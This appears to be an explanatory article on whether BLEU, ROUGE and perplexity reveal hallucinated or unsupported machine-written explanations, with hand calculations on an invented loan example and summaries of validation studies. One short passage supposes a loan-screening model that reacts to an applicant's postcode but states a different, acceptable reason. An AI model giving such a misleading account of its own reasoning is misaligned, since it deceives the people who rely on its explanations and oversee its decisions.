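# BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity as signs of hallucination in generated explanations

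## What does it mean for an explanation to be supported by its source?

BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity are automatic scores for machine-written text. BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a text shares with another text, usually one that a person wrote for the same task. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 for grading machine translation, and Lin adapted the idea to summaries with ROUGE two years later. Researchers have since used all three scores to judge whether a model's explanation for an answer is supported by the evidence it was given.

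An explanation that its source does not support is usually called a hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence. This definition combines several properties, and an explanation can have one without another.

A generated explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for an answer, a decision or a claim, including step-by-step reasoning. Its source is the material it should rest on, such as a document, a table or the passages that a search returned. A reference is a human-written text with which researchers compare the model's text, and it is not the source. An invented loan decision shows how they differ:

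- Source: "The loan was refused because the applicant's income was below the limit. Her credit history was good."
- Reference: "The loan was refused because her income was too low."
- Explanation A: "She did not earn enough to qualify."
- Explanation B: "The loan was refused because her credit was too low."

Anyone who reads the source will accept A and reject B, even though A shares no words with the source or the reference and B differs from the reference by one word.

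### Four properties of an explanation

A source supports a statement when the statement follows from what the source contains. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) builds a procedure for human annotators around this definition and tests it on conversational question answering, summaries and descriptions of tables. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) counts a statement as accurately attributed only if the source backs all of it, and treats each sentence as one statement so that a reader can check it. By this standard, "The loan was refused because her income and her savings were too low" fails if the source supports only one of the two reasons.

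An explanation can be supported by its source without copying it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination. Explanation A needs one small inference, that an applicant with an income below the limit could not qualify. How much inference to allow is a matter of judgement, but most readers would probably not accept "She is poor" as supported.

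Factuality is agreement with the world, whether or not the source contains the fact. Suppose a clerk mistyped the applicant's income and she in fact earned well above the limit. The source would still support A, and A would be false. The reverse also happens. Maynez and colleagues describe a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, from which one model produced a summary that dated the election to 2016. The year was correct, and it appeared nowhere in the article. (The same summary named the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP who does not exist.)

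Fluency is how well formed and natural a text is, regardless of whether it is true. A and B are equally fluent. Poor fluency used to give some warning of error, because older language models often produced obvious nonsense along with their false statements. Alansari and Luqman point out that hallucinations have become harder to spot because modern output is so fluent.

The remaining property is faithfulness to the computation that produced the model's answer. For example, a model that screens loan applications might react to the applicant's postcode but write explanation A when someone asks for its reason. The source supports A, which reads well and may be true of the bank's rules, but A misreports what drove the model's answer. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related idea, the "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but the model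 reached it by flawed reasoning or without a basis in its training data. BLEU and ROUGE are calculated from two texts, and perplexity from a text and the probabilities that a language model assigns to its words. None of the three uses information about the computation behind the answer, so none can show whether an explanation reports it faithfully.

Readers of this literature can easily misread the term "faithfulness." Maynez and colleagues, like many others, use it to mean support by the source, so a high score in such a study is not evidence of how the model works internally.

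### Contradicting the source and adding to it

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that a reader can neither confirm nor refute from the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article about the US drug regulator approving the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary dates the approval to 2021, the error is an intrinsic hallucination. If it mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination, though it could well be true.

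Explanation B is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source, according to which her credit history was good and the loan was refused because of her income. An extrinsic hallucination would be "The loan was refused because her income fell below the limit after she changed jobs." She may have changed jobs, but nothing in the source supports or contradicts this.

Studies draw this line in different places, so their hallucination rates are not directly comparable. Maynez and colleagues count any misuse of material from the document as intrinsic, even if it does not directly contradict the document. For example, they include a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm that he ever held it. The definition of extrinsic hallucination in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language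 Models* (2025) also requires inconsistency with the model's training data, which nobody can check from the source and the explanation alone. The formal definition from Li and colleagues is the furthest from ordinary usage. It covers every response outside a set of accepted answers, and they concede that this would include a correct answer in different words. In the loan case, explanation A would be a hallucination if the reference were the only accepted answer.

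Researchers disagree about whether adding true information that is not in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are factual and improve the summary, such as knowledge of the game in a sports report. For explanations, the stricter view that even true additions are faults seems right. An explanation describes what the evidence was, so an invented reason misleads the reader about the evidence even when the reason is true. On this view, a hallucination is any content that the source does not support or, where there is no source, any false content.

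Additions are far more common than contradictions, at least in summaries. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries that four models wrote of 500 BBC articles. Counting only words that all three marked, they found intrinsic hallucinations (contradictions) in 17 to 20 percent of each model's summaries and extrinsic ones (additions) in 63 to 72 percent. Over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were factually wrong. These rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems, because the models date from 2020 or before and this kind of summary is prone to embellishment.

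Their finding about the human references has held up better. Journalists had written the reference summaries as introductions to their own articles, and 77 percent of those summaries contained something the article did not support, mostly background knowledge. A reference can be true and well written and still go beyond the source, so similarity to the reference does not guarantee that the source supports an explanation.

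### Proxy metrics and how researchers check them

The direct way to learn whether a source supports an explanation is to have people read both. Papineni and colleagues complained that human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, while developers needed to know the effect of each day's changes. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of one annual summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours of work. A program evaluates text in moments at almost no cost, and it returns the same score every time if everyone uses the same settings, whereas human judges differ in how lenient they are.

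Such a score is a proxy metric, a number that is easy to compute and stands in for the property of interest. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) compares it to the surrogate endpoints of clinical medicine. An AIDS trial, for example, may measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of how long or how well they live. Using a proxy is legitimate only if there is evidence that it predicts the property it stands in for.

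To gather that evidence, researchers run a validation study: they score a set of texts with the metric, collect human ratings of the same texts and compare the two. Often they report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If people rate three explanations 1, 3 and 5 and the metric gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is 1. (Pearson's version asks how nearly the points lie on a straight line, Spearman's only whether the two rankings agree.)

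Precision and recall apply once someone has chosen a cut-off and treats every text on the wrong side of it as a hallucination. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of all hallucinations that the metric flags. If 20 of 100 explanations are hallucinations, and the metric flags 10 explanations of which 8 are hallucinations, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. In BLEU and ROUGE, the same two words refer instead to shares of matching word sequences.

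AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a metric gives a random hallucination a more suspicious score than a random correct text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, while a metric that ranks the hallucination as more suspicious in three of every four pairs has an AUROC of 0.75.

Precision and recall can make a useless detector look good. If 80 of 100 explanations are hallucinations, a program that flags every explanation has a precision of 0.8 and perfect recall. Only its AUROC of 0.5 shows that it can't tell hallucinations from other explanations. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found two published metrics that classified every response in two collections of dialogue as a hallucination. Because most of the responses were hallucinations, the two metrics appeared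 to agree with much better ones.

Human ratings also validate a metric only for the qualities the raters judged. Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of ten English speakers, who judged the translations only on readability and fluency. The correlation was 0.96 for ten native speakers of Chinese, the language of the originals. Lin compared ROUGE with ratings of content coverage, meaning how much of a human-written summary appeared in the machine's version. Neither study asked people to check each statement against a source.

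### Why a good average says little about one text

The 0.99 correlation was calculated from five data points. Papineni and colleagues used one BLEU score for the whole output of each of three translation programs and two human translators. ROUGE's first validation also compared averages for whole systems, and *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists both metrics as initially having only system-level evidence.

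Averaging hides a metric's errors on individual texts because they tend to cancel. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but over a large test set this problem affects all systems alike. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged this, and explicitly limited their claim of agreement with human judgement to average scores, excluding scores for individual sentences.

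A metric can correlate perfectly with support across models and still be unable to separate one model's supported explanations from its unsupported ones. This would happen if five models wrote explanations that their sources supported 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time, and the metric gave every explanation from the first model 0.5, every explanation from the second 0.6, and so on up to 0.9. The scores would match the models' rates of support exactly. But every explanation from the 90 percent model would score 0.9, whether or not its source supported it, so the metric's AUROC on that model's output would be 0.5.

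Real metrics show the same pattern, but less extremely. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human scores is above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across single segments. Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. In translation, they were mostly 0.7 or higher for whole systems but poor for individual texts. Outside translation, they were poor for both. He concluded that the evidence does not support using BLEU to evaluate individual texts.

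The system-level correlations are somewhat suspect. A typical comparison includes so few systems that one or two very bad ones, which almost any metric will score low, can produce most of the correlation. When Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, removed two outliers from a set of eleven English-to-Kazakh translation systems, BLEU's correlation with human scores fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Most practical comparisons are between systems of similar quality, where the correlations are weaker. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, estimated that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near zero for pairs of summarisers with close automatic scores.

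For the BBC summaries, ROUGE scores were enough to identify the best of the four models, but they were a poor guide to whether an individual summary was supported by its source. The model with the highest ROUGE scores also had the largest share of fully supported summaries, although that share was only 27 percent. Across individual summaries, the correlation between ROUGE and the annotators' verdicts on support was between 0.16 and 0.20.

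## How are BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity calculated?

BLEU and ROUGE range from 0 to 1, while perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit. The loan example is short enough to calculate all three by hand. Its reference is "The loan was refused because her income was too low." Explanation A, which the source supports, is "She did not earn enough to qualify." Explanation B, which the source contradicts, is "The loan was refused because her credit was too low." The calculations below ignore capital letters and full stops, so B and the reference have ten words each and A has seven.

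### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues assumed that a good machine translation resembles a professional human one. BLEU measures this resemblance by counting n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For example, "the loan" is a 2-gram and "the loan was" is a 3-gram.

The calculation starts with the share of the explanation's n-grams that also appear in the reference. This share is the n-gram precision, written p₁ for single words, p₂ for pairs and so on. For explanation B:

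| Length of n-gram | Number in B | Number also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9/10 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 7/9 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 3/7 |

The only wrong word is "credit", but it causes mismatches in one unigram, two word pairs, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, so precision drops quickly as the n-grams get longer.

Simple precision can reward repetition. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect single-word precision of 7/7, because each of its words appears in the reference. Papineni and colleagues prevented this by clipping the counts, so that an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice there, so the precision falls to 2/7. Clipping does not change the precision of B, because "was" occurs twice in both B and its reference.

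BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. For B, the product is 0.1875 and its fourth root is about 0.66. Papineni and colleagues chose the geometric mean because precision shrinks roughly exponentially as n-grams get longer, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect single-word precision.

Precision takes no account of what an explanation leaves out. "The loan was refused" has a precision of 1 at all four lengths, although it gives no reason at all. To stop very short texts from winning, BLEU multiplies the geometric mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the generated text (c) and the length of the reference (r):

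$$\mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The four words of "The loan was refused" against the reference's ten give a penalty of e^(−1.5), or 0.22, and that is also the text's BLEU score. B is as long as the reference, so its penalty is 1 and its score stays at 0.66. The whole formula, often called BLEU-4 because it stops at 4-grams, is:

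$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Explanation A shares no words with the reference ("to" and "too" are different words), so all its precisions are 0, which makes its BLEU score 0.

The score also depends on where a wrong word appears. "The loan was refused because her income was too high" means the opposite of the reference and, like B, differs from it by one word. But here the wrong word comes last, so it belongs to only one n-gram of each length. The precisions are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7, and the score is 0.88.

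BLEU can use several references at once. An n-gram counts if it appears in any of them, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the generated text. If a second person had written "She did not earn enough", A's score would rise from 0 to 0.61 because that reference happens to use A's words, while B's would stay at 0.66. A third supported explanation in yet another wording would still score 0.

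Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for a whole test set, so the program adds up the matches and the n-grams over all the texts before it divides. A test set of only A and B would have a single-word precision of 9/17 and a BLEU score of 0.34, while the average of their separate scores is 0.33. A test set with thousands of sentences nearly always has some matches at every n-gram length. A single short text often has no matches at one or more lengths, and one precision of 0 makes the whole product 0. "Her income was low" is supported and takes every word from the reference, but its only 4-gram does not occur there, so its BLEU score is 0.

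Software usually avoids such zeros by smoothing, which replaces a count of 0 with a small positive number. "Her income was low" scores 0.14 if that number is 0.5 and 0.10 if it is 0.1. The BLEU score of a single explanation therefore depends partly on the smoothing rule.

### ROUGE

Lin designed ROUGE for summaries, where the main worry was that a program would miss content that a human summariser had included. ROUGE therefore divides by the number of n-grams in the reference, whereas BLEU divides by the number in the generated text:

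$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}N} = \frac{\text{number of matching n-grams}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference that the generated text recovers. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. B recovers nine of the reference's ten words and seven of its nine pairs, so it scores 0.90 on ROUGE-1 and 0.78 on ROUGE-2. The two scores are not averaged, so a text can score 0 on ROUGE-2 and still get credit on ROUGE-1.

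ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps. B and the reference share the nine words "the loan was refused because her ... was too low", so B's ROUGE-L is 9/10, or 0.90. A scores 0 on all three versions.

The gap between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L shows how much word order matters. "Her income was too low because the loan was refused" uses exactly the same words as the reference but reverses cause and effect. Its ROUGE-1 is 1.00. The longest subsequence it shares with the reference is "her income was too low", five words of ten, so its ROUGE-L is 0.50.

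Recall can't fall when a text gets longer. Adding "after she changed jobs" to the reference sentence produces an extrinsic hallucination, and its recall is still 1.00 on every version of ROUGE. This mattered less in the summarisation contests for which Lin built the score, because they limited the length of the summaries. Most software now also calculates precision, the share of the generated text that matches, and combines the two in an F1 score:

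$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Ten of the fourteen words in the sentence about changing jobs match the reference, a precision of 0.71. This lowers its ROUGE-1 F1 to 0.83, which is still high for an explanation with an invented detail.

The table below puts these examples side by side, with ROUGE in its recall form.

| Explanation | Supported by the source? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
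|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did not earn enough to qualify. (A) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The loan was refused. | Yes | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| The loan was refused because her credit was too low. (B) | No | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Her income was too low because the loan was refused. | No | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| The loan was refused because her income was too low after she changed jobs. | No | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
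| The loan was refused because her income was too high. | No | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

In these six cases, every unsupported explanation scores better than every supported one. The cases were hand-picked to show the arithmetic, and a word-for-word copy of the reference, which the source supports, would score 1 on every metric in the table. Experiments are needed to find out how often real explanations score this way. The same formulas can also compare an explanation with the source instead of the reference, and they then measure how much it copies from the source.

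### Perplexity

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it gives a probability based on the tokens that come before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

The product is of little use for comparing texts, because each additional token makes it smaller. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a product of about 0.001, and twenty such tokens have a product of about 0.000001, though neither text is more predictable than the other. Taking the nth root removes the effect of length and gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, here 0.5 in both cases. Perplexity is 1 divided by that mean, so both texts have a perplexity of 2. Programs do the same calculation with logarithms, because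 the products soon become too small for a computer to store:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = P(w_1 \ldots w_n)^{-1/n} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\right)$$

The University of Ottawa page *Perplexity* gives the usual interpretation that a perplexity of k means the model's average uncertainty at each step equals that of a choice among k equally likely options. The minimum is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty.

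Suppose each word of the loan sentences is one token, and a model gives a probability of 0.5 to nine of the ten tokens, all except the word that names the reason. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) Without the source, the model has no information about this applicant, so it might give "credit" a probability of 0.4 as the reason for a refusal and "income" a probability of 0.2. When the source is placed before the sentence, the probability of "income" rises to 0.8 and that of "credit" falls to 0.05.

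| | Probability of "income" | Perplexity of the true sentence | Probability of "credit" | Perplexity of the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 0.2 | 2.19 | 0.4 | 2.05 |
| With the source | 0.8 | 1.91 | 0.05 | 2.52 |

The product of nine probabilities of 0.5 and one of 0.2 is 0.00039. The tenth root of that is 0.456, and 1 divided by 0.456 gives the first figure, 2.19.

The false sentence has a lower perplexity than the true one without the source, but a higher perplexity with it. Source-conditioned perplexity is calculated with the source placed before the explanation, but the average covers only the explanation's tokens. Conditioning helps in this example because the invented model uses the source correctly. A real model might give the source too little weight, and its probabilities for the words after "credit" would also change, whereas the example holds them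 at 0.5.

Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, perplexity is calculated without a reference, so having no words in common with one doesn't affect A's perplexity. A could still have a higher perplexity than B if the model assigned lower probabilities to A's words.

### How a wrong word disappears in a long explanation

With the source in front, "income" is 16 times as likely as "credit" (0.8 divided by 0.05). Because perplexity takes the nth root, replacing "income" with "credit" multiplies the perplexity of an n-token text by 16^(1/n). This false reason raises the perplexity by 32 percent in the ten-token sentence, 6 percent in a 50-token text, and only 1.4 percent in a 200-token explanation.

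Harmless variation in wording can easily have a larger effect than that. If four correct but slightly unusual words each have a probability of 0.25, where more common synonyms would have had 0.5, they lower the probability of the text by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. This raises the perplexity exactly as much as the false reason does, whatever the length of the text, so nobody could tell from the two perplexities which explanation was wrong. The probabilities of the individual tokens would still drop sharply at "credit", but averaging hides the drop.

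Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied this effect by having models copy strings of 0s and 1s, a task where mistakes are easy to define. They tested Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, and a small model they had trained on strings of up to 16 digits. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability that each model gave to the final 1 fell so sharply that it would almost certainly miscopy the second string. Yet the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together, because the penalty for one wrong digit was spread over more correct digits.

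The results for Gemma were noisy because it sometimes tried to stop copying too early. But Veličković and colleagues also proved a general version of the result for a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. If such a model can confidently copy the start of some infinite string, however long that start is, then it copies some other strings wrongly with perplexity arbitrarily close to that of the correct copies. The proof covers copying digits, which is a much stricter task than writing explanations. But perplexity is averaged in the same way for both, and a long explanation with one false reason is close to the case they describe.

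One wrong word in a long explanation also has little effect on BLEU and ROUGE. If a 200-word explanation differed from a 200-word reference by one word in the middle, its ROUGE-1 would be 0.995 and its BLEU about 0.99.

### Three uses of perplexity

Researchers apply the perplexity formula to human text, to a model's own output and to the output of a different model. The three results measure different things, but many papers call all of them "perplexity".

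Perplexity was originally used to measure a language model on human text that the model had not seen. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, explains that a good language model should give a high probability to real sentences that were not in its training data. Researchers call such text held-out text because they keep it out of training. They compare models on the same held-out text, and the model with the lowest perplexity predicts it best.

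Speech researchers developed perplexity in the 1970s to measure how difficult a recognition task was. Vocabulary size was a poor guide because, unlike perplexity, it doesn't take context into account. Recognising words from a thousand-word vocabulary can be easier than recognising spoken digits if the context rules out nearly all the words at each step.

Even in speech recognition, perplexity was an imperfect guide to errors. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) describes the poor correlation between perplexity and the rate of wrongly recognised words as well known. It suggests this is because perplexity measures how well a model predicts correct text, whereas a speech recogniser has to choose between similar-sounding alternatives. Choosing between "income" and "credit" is the same kind of problem. A model could predict English very well in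 general, and so have an excellent perplexity on held-out text, but still choose the wrong word.

When the same model writes the explanation and scores it, perplexity measures how confident the model was in its choice of words. The score depends heavily on how the program picks each token. Perplexity tends to be low if the program always picks the most probable token, and rises if it sometimes picks less probable ones at random to vary the text. In the loan example, a model without the source would be more confident in the false sentence (perplexity 2.05) than in the true one (2.19). A later section examines the evidence on whether low confidence is a useful warning of hallucination in practice.

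Researchers often compute the perplexity of text from several systems under a second model, usually to measure fluency. This puts all the systems on one scale, but the result depends on what information the second model has. Suppose the model that writes the explanation has the loan file in its input and the scoring model does not. The writing model gives "income" a probability of 0.8 and produces the true sentence. The scoring model gives "income" a probability of only 0.2, and assigns a lower perplexity to a false sentence from a competing system. A researcher who took lower perplexity as a sign of quality would choose the wrong system. Giving the scoring model the loan file too would make this mistake less likely.

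A claim that an explanation "has low perplexity" is therefore incomplete unless the writer names the scoring model and says what that model had read.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

The formulas don't define what counts as a word or token, so all three scores depend on that choice. The loan calculations above ignored full stops. If the program counts the full stop as a separate token, B gains a match at every length ("low .", "too low ." and so on) and its BLEU score rises from 0.66 to 0.70, although the explanation is no better supported than before.

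*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) shows how much BLEU depends on the way the texts are prepared. Post scored one translation system's output for twelve language pairs against the same references, changing only the preparation. From German into English, the score was 31.2 with one common method of splitting text into tokens and 33.0 with the official method of the annual translation contest. (Papers on translation usually multiply BLEU by 100, so 33.0 means 0.33.) This gap of 1.8 points was the largest he found, and the average was about 1 point. Post notes that many papers announced improvements smaller than that.

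Other choices had similar or larger effects. When he ignored capital letters, the German-to-English score under the official method rose from 33.0 to 34.2. Adding a second reference raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. He also simulated an easy mistake, replacing rare words with a placeholder in the references as well as in the output. Because the placeholders matched each other, the English-to-Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4.

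Readers often can't correct for such differences, because papers leave out the details. Post checked how seven well-known papers had calculated BLEU and could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Even the test data could vary. One popular English-to-German test set had two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know this.

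His remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that takes ordinary text, splits it into tokens by a fixed method and prints a short code listing the settings. It can also download the standard test sets, so users don't have to prepare the references by hand. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a fast version of BLEU for use during model training, still treats SacreBLEU as the standard for published scores.

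A standard program makes scores consistent, but it can score unusual text wrongly. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, written labels that stand for signs, such as "HAMBURG1*". SacreBLEU's default settings split off the asterisks as separate tokens, which then match asterisks in the reference. One output scores 25.61 with the default settings and 10.18 when the labels stay whole. Smoothing raises even the lower score, because the output and the reference have no run of three labels in common. Explanations that quote figures from tables, formulas or computer code probably carry a similar risk, because a tokeniser made for news articles may split their many symbols in unhelpful ways.

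ROUGE scores also depend on settings. Lin's program can reduce words to their stems, so that "refuses" matches "refused", and it can leave out very common words. If it drops "the", "was", "because", "her" and "too", the reference shrinks to "loan refused income low". B then matches three of the four words, and its ROUGE-1 falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The choice between recall and F1 matters just as much. The explanation that invented a change of jobs has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1.00 but an F1 of 0.83. If a paper reports only "ROUGE-1", readers can't tell which settings it used or whether the score is recall or F1.

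Perplexity depends on tokens differently, because the number of tokens is the n in its formula. Suppose a second model gives the true loan sentence the same total probability as the first, 0.00039 without the source, but splits "refused" into "refus" and "ed". The sentence now has eleven tokens, so its perplexity falls from 2.19 to 2.04. This drop is about as large as the difference in perplexity between the true and the false sentence, and it comes entirely from the tokeniser. Models also differ in how they treat punctuation, the ends of sentences and words outside their vocabulary, all of which change perplexity.

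Dividing by the number of characters avoids the problem with tokens, since a text has the same number of characters for every model. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) did this in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, where they tested a model that predicted each word from the two before it. They reported 1.75 bits per character on a varied sample of English, or a perplexity of about 3.4 per character. The true loan sentence comes to 0.22 bits per character with either tokeniser. Scores per character are comparable between two models on the same text, provided that both models were given the same material beforehand. If only one has the source, their scores will differ for that reason too, and changing the unit won't correct for it.

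## Does similarity to a human-written explanation show that an explanation is sound?

Researchers most often grade a generated explanation by comparing it with a human-written one, according to *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), which lists BLEU among the usual scores for free-text explanations. This approach assumes that sound explanations resemble human ones more than unsound explanations do. The loan sentences are an invented counterexample, but several studies have tested the assumption on real explanations by comparing the scores with human judgements.

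### A model that scored as well as a person

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provides human explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. In one pair, the first sentence describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind her, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The annotator explained why the first sentence leaves the second open: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

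Each test pair has three human explanations. To get a human BLEU score, Camburu and colleagues scored the third explanation against the first two and got 22.51 out of 100. Their model's explanations scored 22.40 against the same two references, so by this measure they were about as good as a person's.

Camburu and colleagues graded the model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, with partial credit for those that gave only some of the required reasons. They counted only the 80 pairs for which the model had chosen the right label, because an explanation of a wrong label can't be correct. The explanations earned 34.68 percent of the possible credit. Human explanations were much better, with an error rate of 9.62 percent in a separate sample of 1,000. The researchers concluded that BLEU was not reliable for this task.

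They also built two models that write an explanation first and then choose the label from it. One has an attention mechanism, which lets it refer back to individual words of the two sentences as it writes.

| Who wrote the explanations | BLEU | Correct when graded by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Model that chooses the label first | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Model that explains first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Model that explains first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |
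| A third human annotator | 22.51 | about 90% (separate sample) |

The two later models' explanations were closer to the human references than another person's were, yet about half of one model's explanations and a third of the other's were wrong. The models' explanations were probably closer because training pushes a model towards the annotators' most common phrases, while an individual annotator writes more freely.

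The BLEU scores ranked the three models correctly, though a random ranking would be right one time in six. But they did not measure how many explanations were correct. A developer who compared the model's score of 27.58 with the human score of 22.51 might have concluded that the model explained better than people do.

The human score is low because many of these pairs have several correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues accepted any single valid reason when the first sentence contradicted the second or left its truth open. "The child could be a niece" would therefore be a correct explanation for the swing example, but it shares only the word "child" with the annotator's eleven words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.09. Deleting both occurrences of "not" from the annotator's explanation gives "Child does imply daughter and woman does imply mother," which is wrong but has a ROUGE-1 recall of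 0.82. Camburu and colleagues found a wrong 20-word explanation in real output that was one word away from being correct.

According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use e-SNLI for evaluation draw 50 to 100 human explanations at random and compare them by hand with the model's. A human reader will recognise a paraphrase, but because the comparison is still with a reference, a correct explanation that gives a different reason could lose credit.

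### Ratings of informativeness and clarity

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested eleven automatic scores on explanations of three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which events influence which others. One diagram was about a burglary and earthquake alarm, another linked cloudy weather, rain and a sprinkler to wet grass, and the third linked a harvest and a subsidy to a product's cost and whether people buy it.

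Eighty-five volunteers explained the diagrams in their own words. A different group then rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant the information is) and clarity (how clear the meaning is). Clinciu and colleagues used explanations with top marks for both as the references. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each automatic score and the median human rating for the 142 explanations left after they removed contested ones.

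BERTScore and BLEURT use a language model to compare meanings, so they can give credit for a synonym. The other scores in this table count shared words or word sequences.

| Score | Correlation with informativeness | Correlation with clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words only) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 |
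| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |

All of these correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is about 8 percent for ROUGE-L and informativeness and 15 percent for BLEURT. The two human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

BLEU-4, the standard version, did worst. Its correlations were not statistically distinguishable from zero, probably because short texts so rarely share four consecutive words with a reference. Clinciu and colleagues print nine explanations with their scores, and eight have a BLEU-4 of 0.00, including some of the best and all of the worst. Three of them show how little the scores reveal:

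| Explanation | Informativeness | Clarity | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake." | 7 | 7 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| "A diagram detailing a system whose goal is to make grass wet." | 1.5 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" | 2 | 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The garbled explanation of the harvest diagram has twice the ROUGE-L of the perfect explanation of the alarm. The comparison is loose because the explanations describe different diagrams and so have different references. But if a single cut-off were applied to all the explanations, any value low enough to accept the perfect one would also accept the garbled one.

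The study is limited as evidence about hallucination. People wrote all the explanations, and the bad ones include fragments such as "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT", unlike the fluent errors of a modern language model. Clinciu and colleagues also removed every explanation on which the raters were almost evenly split between good and bad. This probably raised the correlations, because the remaining explanations were easier to judge.

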